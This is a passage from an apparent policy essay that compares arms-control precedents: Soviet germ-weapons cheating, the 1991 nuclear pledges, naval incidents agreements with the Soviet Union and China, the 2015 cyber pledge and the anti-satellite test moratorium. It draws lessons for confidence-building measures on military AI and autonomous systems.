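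The Soviet leadership approved its expansion only months after the messages ended. In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote that the deception may have led Moscow to produce much more anthrax. But in 2014 Leitenberg concluded that it had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. He had interviewed former officials from the Politburo staff and the foreign ministry, and he noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages. Those papers were written fifteen years or more after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence. His two conclusions are compatible if the false reports affected how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they had a programme.

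Leitenberg points out that Soviet intelligence also never identified a site of the supposed American programme between 1971 and 1992. A government that sincerely feared such a programme should have grown more doubtful after two decades of finding nothing. Most likely, many people inside the Soviet programme believed in the American threat, while those promoting it had good reason not to examine the evidence too closely. Better proof that the United States had given up biological weapons might have helped the officers who wanted to stop, but it would not have removed Ovchinnikov's reasons for wanting the Soviet programme.

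Moscow copied the American biological weapons programme but not the decision to end it. In August 1967, a secret decree reviewed evidence of an extensive and successful American programme and ordered similar Soviet preparations. Garthoff could find only a reference to the decree in an archive index. Soviet scientists learned from books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, and apparently copied bomblet designs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. Leitenberg judged that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 extended something already visible in the American programme before 1969.

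### Bush's announcement and Gorbachev's reply

Short-range, or tactical, nuclear weapons are meant for use on or near a battlefield. In 1991 they included artillery shells, bombs and the warheads of short-range missiles. The Soviet Union had almost 22,000 of them, according to an unofficial estimate that Sokov and Potter call authoritative in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*.

That August, hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Gorbachev and failed. Bush immediately began discussing with his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, how to take advantage of Soviet weakness. He wanted to move quickly on short-range weapons because of possible unrest in the Soviet republics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. A treaty would have taken far too long. He also wanted to act because the Cold War was ending, he was restructuring the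 armed forces, and opposition to nuclear weapons was growing in Germany and South Korea.

On 27 September Bush phoned Gorbachev to warn him, then promised on television to eliminate all American ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove the nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines. Some of the naval warheads would be stored and the rest dismantled. He also cut the stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two thirds. The military chiefs had been willing to eliminate short-range naval weapons completely, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. The government did not decide to retire those warheads until 2010.

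Gorbachev called back on 5 October with pledges that largely matched Bush's. Some went further, according to History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016). After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yeltsin renewed the pledges in January 1992 and promised a somewhat deeper cut in air-launched weapons. The American, Soviet and Russian pledges became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

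It is unclear who followed whom. Bush's initiative took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016), which published the declassified records. The Soviet military had also begun removing short-range warheads from most of the outlying republics before Bush spoke. In Azerbaijan, a nationalist movement with an armed wing had tried to seize some. Gorbachev wanted to save money, and his staff calculated how much the cuts would bring in. He also needed to look like a leader again after the attempted coup. The CIA thought this explained the speed and scope of his reply, according to World History Commons.

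This looks a good deal like harmony, since Moscow had its own reasons to pull the weapons back whatever Washington did. But Bush's move probably still mattered, because it gave Gorbachev an occasion to announce cuts far larger than the removal already under way and made it easier to present them as part of an exchange between equals.

### What Russia carried out

The pledges were politically but not legally binding, and neither side could inspect the other. In his reply, Gorbachev proposed negotiating a binding treaty on short-range weapons that included verification, but the United States was not ready to do so, and the Soviet Union soon fell apart. His request for verification was a change from 1972, when the two governments agreed to leave inspection out of a treaty.

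The two sides then disagreed about what they had promised. American officials understood "central storage" to mean depots far from the bases that held the missiles, ships or aircraft. For Russia it meant any depot run by the defence ministry department that guards nuclear weapons. Some of those depots were on naval bases, so a warhead in central storage could still be close to the ship that would carry it. The head of that department, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said in 2007 that Russia could put the weapons back on ships and submarines if it had to.

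The numbers are also uncertain. Since 2004 Russia has said that it cut its Soviet-era short-range weapons by 75 per cent, but it has never disclosed how many it started with. Verkhovtsev said the pledges required a cut of only 64 per cent, which would mean Russia did more than it promised. But in November 1991 the CIA calculated that carrying out Gorbachev's pledges alone would destroy almost 75 per cent, according to an excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media. If the CIA was right, Russia did only roughly what Gorbachev had promised. The difference between 64 and 75 per cent is about 2,400 warheads if Russia started with 22,000, the unofficial estimate.

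Outside estimates support a very large reduction. Sokov and Potter put the Russian stock at about 5,000 in the early 2000s, including retired weapons waiting to be dismantled, and cite independent estimates of about 2,000 in active service. They say the two countries together removed at least 25,000 weapons. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* gives a lower figure of perhaps 17,000 withdrawn from service, but still calls these the deepest nuclear reductions to date.

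Both countries missed their deadlines for dismantling the warheads. The United States had planned to finish in 1998 but finished in 2003, mainly because it could dismantle only so many at a time. Russia had planned to finish in 2000. In spring 2004 it told other governments that it was almost done. Six months later its foreign ministry called the pledges a gesture of goodwill and said Russia was no longer bound by them. But Russia kept destroying warheads and most likely finished two or three years later. In 2018 the ministry unexpectedly announced that the initiatives "remain fully relevant for us today".

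Anyone who judged Moscow's compliance by counting its official statements would be wrong in both cases. Moscow claimed to respect the Biological Weapons Convention the whole time it was violating it, and it apparently fulfilled its nuclear pledges after disowning them.

### Why Moscow answered differently

Trust can't explain most of the difference between the two Soviet responses. Gorbachev was a reformer who trusted the West, unlike Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader in 1971, but Gorbachev dealt with both weapons. He was still denying the germ programme in the summer of 1991, when relations with the United States were about as good as they had ever been, and a few months later he matched Bush's cuts to short-range nuclear weapons.

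Leitenberg points out that Gorbachev was politically weak during those months and had moved towards the hardliners. That may explain the denials before August. But the germ programme continued into 1992, even though the failed coup had discredited the hardliners. Gorbachev was able to order the withdrawal of thousands of nuclear warheads in a week, but he either would not or could not stop the germ programme.

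Fear of losing control explains the nuclear case best. Thousands of fairly small weapons were scattered across republics that were about to become foreign countries, and people had already tried to take some. Washington feared as much as Moscow did that some would go missing. The same fear should have applied to biological weapons, since the plant that replaced Sverdlovsk was in Kazakhstan. But while Moscow could bring nuclear warheads home publicly and be praised for it, publicly withdrawing biological weapons would have meant admitting that it had broken a treaty for more than fifteen years. In November 1986 the Politburo had begun to discuss quietly destroying the stocks and keeping the rest of the programme, but the destruction apparently did not start until late 1989.

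Military value only partly explains why Moscow matched the nuclear cuts but kept its biological weapons programme. By 1991 the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact had dissolved and neither army had much use for short-range nuclear weapons in central Europe, which certainly made the cuts easier. As for biological weapons, Ovchinnikov and Smirnov promised in 1971 that genetic engineering would produce far better ones. Many former Soviet scientists believed the weapons were meant for China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969. If they were right, American restraint could not have removed that motive. Yet by 1990 the Soviet stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains, and the means of delivery could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. Moscow continued the programme despite two decades of modest results, which suggests that it had reasons besides the weapons'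 usefulness in war.

Domestic politics is the best candidate. Brezhnev left military questions to the generals, and so few people knew of the germ programme that hardly anyone could argue against it. The scientists and officers who knew about it depended on it for their budgets. Brezhnev also reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that better relations with the West were temporary and that big military programmes would continue meanwhile, so a new weapon may have helped him reassure critics. A small group of officials also prepared the Soviet decision in 1991, but Gorbachev needed those cuts for his own political position. Smirnov's successors had strong reasons to protect the germ programme, and they lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo about it.

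Secrecy mattered most where a government wanted to cheat. A fermenter can make vaccines one month and anthrax the next, and inspectors who visit in between may see nothing wrong. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so Moscow could sign it and run a weapons programme at little risk. The 1991 nuclear pledges had no inspectors either, and warheads are easy to hide, but Russia appears to have carried out most of them. Inspections would have settled the arguments about numbers and storage, but apparently weren't needed to make Moscow want the cuts.

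Later American presidents tried the same approach when Moscow no longer feared that its weapons would fall into the wrong hands. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Vladimir Putin that the United States was ready to cut its nuclear arsenal by two thirds and proposed doing so without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and got a very short one. In 2013 Barack Obama suggested that the two presidents jointly declare a further cut of about a third in their long-range warheads. Moscow refused unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia distrusts informal arrangements and would consider copying another American announcement only if it met Russian concerns, or at least did not make them worse.

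## Rules to prevent collisions between rival ships and aircraft

In May 1972, the Soviet Union and the United States signed an agreement on how their warships and aircraft should behave near each other. The Soviet Union largely kept it, even though it was already preparing to break the germ weapons treaty it had signed a month earlier. Because the agreement limited conduct rather than weapons, it is a closer precedent for military AI than the cuts in germ and nuclear weapons. The United States has sought similar conduct from China since the 1990s with much less success, even though China has signed rules that resemble those in the Soviet agreement.

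### Why Moscow agreed in 1972

Until about 1960, dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces happened mostly in the air, as American planes collected intelligence along the Soviet border and sometimes inside it. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) cites one account that the United States lost more than 200 airmen. As the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into an ocean-going one, the dangerous encounters moved to the sea. By the late 1960s, ships were bumping one another, and ships and planes on both sides were making threatening runs at each other, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970.

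Redden and Saunders think the Soviets changed their minds mainly because they feared escalation. In 1970 the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels, which showed how many ships from both sides could end up near each other. A collision between two of them might draw in other ships before leaders in either capital understood what had happened. A Soviet interpreter at the talks said privately that the admirals worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to command so far from home.

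The Soviet Union had also begun to spy on American coasts and fleets much as the Americans spied on its own, so each side could harass the other's patrols. Relations were improving, and the Soviet navy gained prestige at home as the only service with formal ties to its American counterpart. The evidence doesn't show exactly how much each motive mattered. But none of them required an American example of restraint, and the Americans had set none, since they had been harassing Soviet ships too. The Soviet Union accepted the bargain the United States offered once the Soviet navy had as much to lose as the American navy.

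### The rules and the yearly review

The agreement requires ships to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations and keep a safe distance when watching its vessels. It forbids mock attacks, shining lights at a ship's bridge and aerobatics overhead. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. A 1973 protocol extended the ban on mock attacks to non-military ships.

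Complaints go through naval attachés, and the two navies meet every year to review them. The historian David Winkler wrote for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2023 that the meetings stayed out of the news and that the US Navy had a stamp for the documents reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY". An American diplomat who attended in the mid-1980s heard a Soviet admiral admit that one of his pilots had broken the rules and promise that the pilot would be punished.

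The reviews continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet forces of repeated violations around the USS Harlan County, which was watching an exercise in the Barents Sea. The US Navy's chief considered postponing the May review, but a Pentagon legal adviser replied that the review was the place to seek redress, and the delegation went to Moscow (Winkler, 2022, *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*). The Americans declined the usual lavish outings, and their annoyed hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan. In 1985, however, Washington delayed a review by six months after an American officer was killed in East Germany.

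Incidents fell from a hundred a year to forty within two years of the agreement, according to Pedrozo (2012). John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, the Soviets stopped it. After Soviet complaints, American pilots had likewise changed how they approached Soviet bombers. In 1985 Lehman said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

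These figures are American, and the praise comes from an American official describing his own service's work. Incidents had also dropped in late 1968 and 1969, with no agreement in place, before rising again in 1970, so warmer relations could partly explain a two-year fall. Lehman's later remark is better evidence that the rules worked, because incidents were still low in 1985, after years of cold relations.

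The rules worked less well where Washington and Moscow disagreed about who had a right to be in an area. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped American warships off Crimea, in waters that Moscow claimed and the Americans insisted they could cross. Nearly all the trouble with China has come from disagreements of this kind.

### What China signed and what it did

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which set up regular talks on safety at sea. The American negotiators, whom Winkler advised, avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because of its association with the Cold War. The text was vaguer than the American agreement with the Soviet Union and had no detailed rules. American officers wanted to use the talks to work out procedures, while the Chinese wanted to discuss wider political and military questions.

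In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane in international airspace. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, where China held its 24 crew members for eleven days until the two governments settled the matter, according to the Atlantic Council. Contacts between the two militaries then stopped for more than a year. In 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the Impeccable, an American survey ship, 75 miles south of Hainan. A man on one of the vessels, a trawler, apparently tried to snag the Impeccable's towed sonar with a grappling hook.

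China accepted more specific rules in 2014. That April, the Chinese navy hosted a meeting at which 21 Pacific navies reaffirmed a voluntary code of signals for unplanned encounters at sea. In November, the American and Chinese defence ministers signed rules of behaviour for ships. The rules included a ban on simulating attacks by aiming guns or fire-control radars, and the ban used language negotiated for the 1972 agreement. Rules for aircraft followed ten months later.

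China had now copied the norm in words and, at least on paper, in rules, but its practice was uneven. In 2018 a Chinese warship came within 45 yards of the destroyer USS Decatur, according to Radio Free Asia (2023). Between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, the Pentagon recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft and around 100 similar cases involving allies, according to a report quoted by Fox News. The Pentagon said this was more than in the preceding decade, according to FlightGlobal.

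The Pentagon's summary of its *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) states that risky intercepts of American aircraft had declined since late 2023, but it gives no figure for the decline. It adds that unsafe manoeuvres near allied forces continued.

All these counts come from the United States, which also decides which intercepts count as risky. The two sides in an intercept can disagree about what happened. In October 2023 a Canadian officer said his patrol plane had been "solidly in international airspace" when Chinese jets intercepted it, but Beijing said the plane had intruded over an island that China claims. The counts also leave out how many patrols the Americans flew. But more patrols alone could hardly explain the rise. If two years produced more risky intercepts than the previous ten, the yearly rate was over five times as high, and American patrols would have had to increase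 more than fivefold to account for it. Some of the rise might have come from the United States classing more kinds of intercept as risky.

The timing suggests that the rules had little to do with either the rise or the fall in intercepts. They were in force throughout, and their text did not change. The maritime safety talks lapsed after December 2021, as VOV World reported, and resumed only in April 2024, some months after intercepts had begun to decline. The decline roughly coincided with a November 2023 summit at which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore military contacts. Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the Pacific, thought Chinese crews had been ordered to be more aggressive. If he was right, new orders would explain the decline better than the rules would.

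### Does danger serve Beijing's purposes?

Redden and Saunders argue that the agreements with China were adequate and that Beijing's aims were the problem. Coastal states have special economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States and most other countries hold that foreign forces may operate in that zone, but China regards American surveillance there as illegal and hostile. Risky intercepts make these patrols more dangerous, and Beijing expects Washington to worry about losing a crew more than Beijing does. One Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, but "we care about national security more".

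On this view, rules that prevent collisions disadvantage China because they make American patrols safer and so more frequent. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, came close to this position in June 2023. According to Breaking Defense, he said codes of conduct already existed and asked why all the incidents happened near China. His remedy was for foreign ships and planes to stay away and "mind your own business".

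If China makes encounters dangerous to keep American forces away, its forces should behave worse near home than elsewhere, and they have. While Chinese vessels were harassing American survey ships, the two navies were working together professionally against pirates in the Gulf of Aden. But the same pattern would appear if Chinese officers resented patrols they thought illegal and had not considered how safety rules would affect the number of flights.

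The claim that safer patrols become more frequent is harder to check, because that would take a count of patrols before and after each agreement, and the Pentagon's intercept figures don't include one. When the talks resumed in 2024, the head of the American delegation said his country would keep operating wherever international law allowed. An American officer would say that anyway, but if it is true, neither danger nor safety rules change the number of patrols much. Beijing also signed the rules, which is odd if it expected them to bring more American patrols to its coast. It may, however, have valued the diplomacy more than the result. War on the Rocks describes a pattern in which China negotiates such arrangements to repair relations but doubts they would be useful in a crisis.

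In 2012, Redden and Saunders wrote that China's interests might change over the next 10 to 15 years as its navy sailed farther and became exposed to the same treatment, as the Soviet navy had. Doshi (2020) thought this was happening, and that outside Asia China and the United States had equivalent interests in managing risk. CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* reports that China's two operational carriers spent nearly twice as many days beyond the island chain off its coast in 2025 as in 2024. Yet the worst run of intercepts on record came in 2021 to 2023, when China's reach was already growing, so wider exposure alone evidently did not produce restraint near home.

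Winkler gives other reasons why the Chinese arrangements work less well than the Soviet one. The two sides now publicize each other's misconduct, so a Chinese admiral is unlikely to admit to bad flying. The 1972 agreement bound both governments, but the Chinese texts bind only the defence ministries, and Beijing has often ordered its ministry to break off contact. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that by October 2023 the American commander in the Pacific had waited two and a half years for two Chinese counterparts to agree to speak to him. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes that China uses such contacts to reward or punish the United States.

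Some Americans have not wanted a Soviet-style agreement either. In *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, Pedrozo objected that it would give the Chinese navy the status of a global navy. He also thought American and Chinese interpretations of the law of the sea were irreconcilable, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union had both wanted open oceans.

The talks have gone better recently. The two militaries met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November, where they reviewed a year of conduct under the 2014 rules, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026). In the Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese military commentator Song Zhongping called for the rules to be refined regularly. But the underlying dispute remains. After the Hawaii meeting, the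 Chinese navy repeated that it opposed "close-in reconnaissance", The Standard reported.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The 1972 agreement is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step, such as a hotline or a notice of exercises, that lowers the risk of accident or misreading between rivals. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who later went to the Pentagon, proposed such measures for military AI. Under their suggested agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, states would adopt "rules of the road" for how the systems behave, mark them to show how autonomous they are, and keep them out of certain areas. Officers could also use a direct channel to ask about an unfamiliar drone before it caused trouble.

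Horowitz and Scharre worry about places such as the South China Sea, where forces meet daily without being at war. A human captain can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous vessel will do what it was programmed to do, even if its commander would have wanted something else. The other side may not know whether a shot was a deliberate signal or a mistake. If the vessel loses its communications link, its government may be unable to call it back.

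Such an agreement would be much easier to verify than rules on testing, because a ship's crew can see how close a drone came. It would also be easier to program a drone to keep a minimum distance than to follow the 1972 instruction that pilots use the greatest caution and prudence. A drone's markings would be harder to trust, since a rival could repaint it or change its software.

Autonomy could also make the dispute with China worse. The risk that people will die helps deter dangerous intercepts. With no crew on either aircraft, both governments might accept more collisions, and an agreement meant to protect lives would lose some of its appeal. Beijing's suspicion about safer patrols also has an American counterpart in the worry, shared by RAND, Imbrie and Kania, that safer AI would be easier for rivals to field.

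Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, applies the idea to the AI dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026. Such measures can make each side more transparent to the other and help them talk, which may lower the risk of accidental escalation. She does not count them as arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and would neither slow AI development nor change the balance of power. A channel also helps only if it is answered, and according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?*, Beijing does not always answer its existing hotlines because doing so is a political decision that needs senior approval.

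Horowitz and Scharre accept that confidence-building depends on shared interests and has a mixed record. India and China had several confidence-building agreements on their disputed Himalayan border, and their troops still fought there in 2020. But both sides generally kept to agreements from 1996 and 2005 and did not use firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

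## Two recent American norms: no hacking for commercial gain, and no destructive satellite tests

The rules for ships and aircraft were bargains between forces that kept getting in each other's way. In two later cases, the United States asked other countries to follow a norm that it said it already followed. In 2015 it got China to promise not to steal companies' secrets by hacking, and it did so mainly by threatening to punish the thefts. In 2022 it promised not to destroy satellites in missile tests, then gathered support from other governments. Neither China nor Russia has joined that promise.

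### Which kind of spying Washington objected to

American officials accept that governments, including their own, break into foreign computers to learn about other countries' armed forces and diplomats. But they object when a government steals a company's designs and gives them to a competitor. Barack Obama said in 2015 that the United States did not spy for commercial gain, according to the American Presidency Project's transcript.

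The distinction suits the United States, which would gain little by stealing for its large companies because they are private and many lead their industries. China had more to gain because it was trying to catch up. The Chinese state also owns many of the country's biggest companies, so its interests are harder to separate from theirs.

The distinction is also hard to apply. *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security firm FireEye, describes hackers who took files on navigation technology that either a navy or a manufacturer might want. FireEye could not tell which kind of spying this was without knowing who used the files. In 2014 American prosecutors charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of data on the C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. FireEye calls that economic espionage, but a rival's fighter is an ordinary target for an intelligence service.

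Beijing denied the American accusations of commercial hacking. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents about American spying, just as Obama was preparing to raise the thefts with Xi Jinping. The leaks gave Beijing a good reason to doubt any restraint the United States practised, and the Global Times later wrote that Snowden had exposed American hypocrisy.

### The threats before the pledge

In February 2013 the cybersecurity company Mandiant traced years of thefts to a unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five officers from that unit, the first time it had charged a foreign government's personnel with commercial hacking. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that let his government freeze hackers' property. By that September, newspapers were reporting that he was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies.

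Obama also used stronger language before Xi's state visit, calling the thefts "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. He told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show he was more than "mildly upset".

On 25 September 2015, Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (Conventus Law, 2015). Xi had accepted the American distinction between hacking for commercial gain and spying for the government, and both countries could continue the second. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with hacking cases and to review the responses twice a year.

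Xi's promise gave up little on paper, because he had always denied that his government stole for companies. Obama made clear that he might still impose sanctions. "Are words followed by action?" he asked at the press conference, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

### What FireEye counted

FireEye tried to answer Obama's question by studying 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It used data since early 2013 from its investigations for hacked clients and from its monitoring products. It counted a compromise whenever a group got into a victim's network remotely, and found 262, with 182 in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries.

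FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its promise, in a story Fortune republished as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's promise. The sharpest drop came in the summer of 2015, before his visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid embarrassment. The thefts did not stop after the visit. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them collected files on navigation software from an American technology company.

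The count probably exaggerates the fall. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mostly its customers', and it inferred who the hackers were from clues such as their working hours and the language settings in their software. Hackers who had learned to hide would have seemed to have stopped, and at least one group did replace its tools after a report exposed them. Victims also take a long time to notice intrusions, so counts like this are too low for the last few months they cover. That delay doesn't explain the earlier part of the decline well, though, because by June 2016 FireEye had had well over a year to discover the intrusions of late 2014.

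The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the 2015 agreement allowed. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking dozens of companies in association with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and said the hacking had broken Xi's promise. China denied it. The men charged in 2014 had been soldiers, so part of the earlier decline may have occurred because work moved from the army to the ministry.

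### Pressure, reorganisation or persuasion

The timing suggests that American pressure helped reduce the hacking. Intrusions were still high in April 2014, the Justice Department charged the five officers in May, and the decline started that summer. It was steepest when Obama was openly preparing sanctions. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, credited the charges and the embarrassment caused by Mandiant's 2013 report, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. He had an obvious interest in believing that the report had mattered.

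Xi was also reorganising the armed forces. His campaign against corruption targeted officers who used state resources for their own purposes, presumably including those who hacked for companies on the side. In February 2014 he put himself in charge of a new group on internet security. These changes came early enough to have started the decline in intrusions. The biggest change, the creation of a single force for cyber operations, came only on 31 December 2015, when intrusions had already fallen a long way. FireEye credited the reforms, public exposure and American pressure together. They may well have worked together, since embarrassment over his officers' hacking would have given Xi another reason to control them.

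The explanation with the least evidence is that the American example persuaded China. By its own account, the United States was already refraining from commercial theft in 2013, when FireEye was tracking 60 to 70 active Chinese groups. If that example had been enough, China should have stopped before anyone threatened sanctions. China also later resumed the theft, which a government that had come to think it wrong would have had no reason to do. Beijing seems to have faced something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which it gained from stealing even while the United States refrained, until Washington threatened sanctions.

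### What a missile does to a satellite

A direct-ascent anti-satellite missile flies up from the Earth and hits a satellite. A satellite in low orbit travels at more than seven kilometres a second, so the impact shatters it, and many of the pieces stay in orbit at similar speeds. Only the thin upper air slows them, so pieces from a low satellite may burn up within a few years, while those from a higher one can stay in orbit for decades.

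In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own satellites more than 800 kilometres up. The test produced over 3,500 pieces large enough to track, and more than 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. In November 2021 Russia hit a dead Soviet satellite in a lower orbit and made more than 1,500 trackable pieces. The seven people on the International Space Station, including Russian cosmonauts, had to shelter in their capsules.

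The United States and India have destroyed satellites too. Secure World Foundation's *Global Counterspace Capabilities* (2026) counts 2,773 catalogued pieces still in orbit from all four countries' tests. About nine tenths of those pieces must therefore come from the single Chinese test.

### The American pledge and who joined it

In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. This safety norm did not ban the missiles themselves, and compliance was unusually easy to check. The State Department called the commitment "verifiable and attributable by many parties", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). Anyone with good radar can detect the debris from a destroyed satellite, whereas whether a hack violates the norm against commercial hacking depends on what the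 hacker meant to do with the stolen files.

Canada joined within a month, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea had joined by October 2022 (The National, 2022). The members of the European Union followed in 2023. In *Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Tests*, Sooi (2023) counted 37 countries that had made the pledge by October 2023. Two years later, the total was 38.

Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States made the pledge. The other 37 countries that made it had never destroyed one, so the norm spread only among countries that had no such tests to stop.

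The pledge won more support at the United Nations, where the General Assembly voted 155 to 9 in December 2022 to call on all countries to make it. Russia and China voted against, along with Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria. India was among the nine countries that abstained. American diplomats had presented the tests mainly as a source of debris, which worried poorer countries whose simple satellites cannot easily dodge it. Voting for the resolution also did not commit a country to the pledge. A South African representative told Sooi that developing countries lacked the technical and legal experts to judge what a pledge would mean for them, so a short resolution was much easier to support. The Philippine representative thought the countries that had the missiles should be the ones to make the pledge.

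### Why Russia and China objected

Russia complained that the pledge would leave some countries without a shield "while others still have a sword". Its argument was that the United States had already proved its own missile worked and now wanted to stop others from proving theirs. That is a fair complaint from Iran, which also made it, but a weak one from Russia or China, since both had already destroyed satellites. Both could also keep practising, because the pledge permits tests in which the missile is aimed to miss. China has tested this way since 2007.

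They had a better case when they called the pledge too narrow. It does not restrict building anti-satellite missiles, deploying them or using them in a war, and it leaves out weapons that attack from orbit. An official from an American ally told Sooi that Washington wanted to keep "a certain flexibility to operate in space" and had worded the pledge accordingly. The United States had not destroyed a satellite since 2008, so the pledge required little change in its behavior.

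The expert who explained the Chinese position to Sooi added that a country under severe threat might want to destroy a satellite as a warning. Beijing wanted to keep that option, though this did not mean it planned a test. The expert also said that the rivalry made it very hard for China to back any American initiative, "and vice-versa". Sooi's Russian expert said that Moscow opposed the resolution partly because its adversaries were promoting it. American sponsorship therefore made the norm less attractive in both capitals, the opposite of what optimists about military AI expect.

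Still, Russia, China and five other governments came close to endorsing the norm in a joint statement in October 2022, which called the pledge "a step in the right direction" but insufficient. They voted against the norm a few weeks later.

### The rival treaty

Russia and China had already proposed a draft treaty that would ban countries from placing weapons in space and from threatening or using force against objects there. The treaty would be legally binding, and they argued that a voluntary promise about one kind of test was trivial by comparison. France replied that the draft left out some threats, including those from the ground, such as anti-satellite missiles.

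Proposing a rival treaty helps a government resist a norm, because it can vote against a restriction while claiming to want a stricter one, and undecided countries have something else to support. A representative of one non-aligned country told Sooi that governments thinking of voting for the American resolution felt they also had to vote for the Russian and Chinese draft. If the sponsors of such a treaty know their opponent will never sign it, they run little risk of having to comply with it.

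An American official called the Russian and Chinese draft treaty on space weapons "hollow and hypocritical", according to Shephard Media's *US dismisses 'hypocritical' draft space weapons treaty*. Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* recounts that Washington opposed the draft for years without offering an alternative, which often put it on the defensive in UN votes. The United States later began to propose rules about responsible behaviour, which led to its 2022 pledge against destructive satellite tests. The American norm was therefore partly a response to the Russian and Chinese proposal.

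The Lowy Institute's October 2026 article *Golden Dome* argues that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little it values. Moscow and Beijing want to ban weapons in orbit, which would stop the American plan to put missile interceptors there. Washington prefers rules about behaviour, starting with the kind of anti-satellite missile tests that Russia and China have conducted.

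Both sides have since moved towards weapons in orbit. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the secretary of the US Air Force, Troy Meink, said for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. China warned of an arms race. In December, American officials said that China had tested a weapon in orbit in October. If they are right, China's own draft treaty would forbid that test.

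Accounts of that weapon differ. Trevithick and Altman (2026) report in *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that Reuters' sources described it as part of a system that could attack another satellite with a missile or projectile. Admiral Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, described it as a missile defence weapon and said that China had tried to conceal the test, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

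### Has either country tested a missile since?

Neither Russia nor China is known to have carried out a destructive missile test since November 2021, and one would be very hard to hide. The October 2026 test used a different kind of weapon, and Reuters' sources said it left no debris field that would endanger other spacecraft. Both countries have therefore acted in line with the pledge for five years, although they voted against it.

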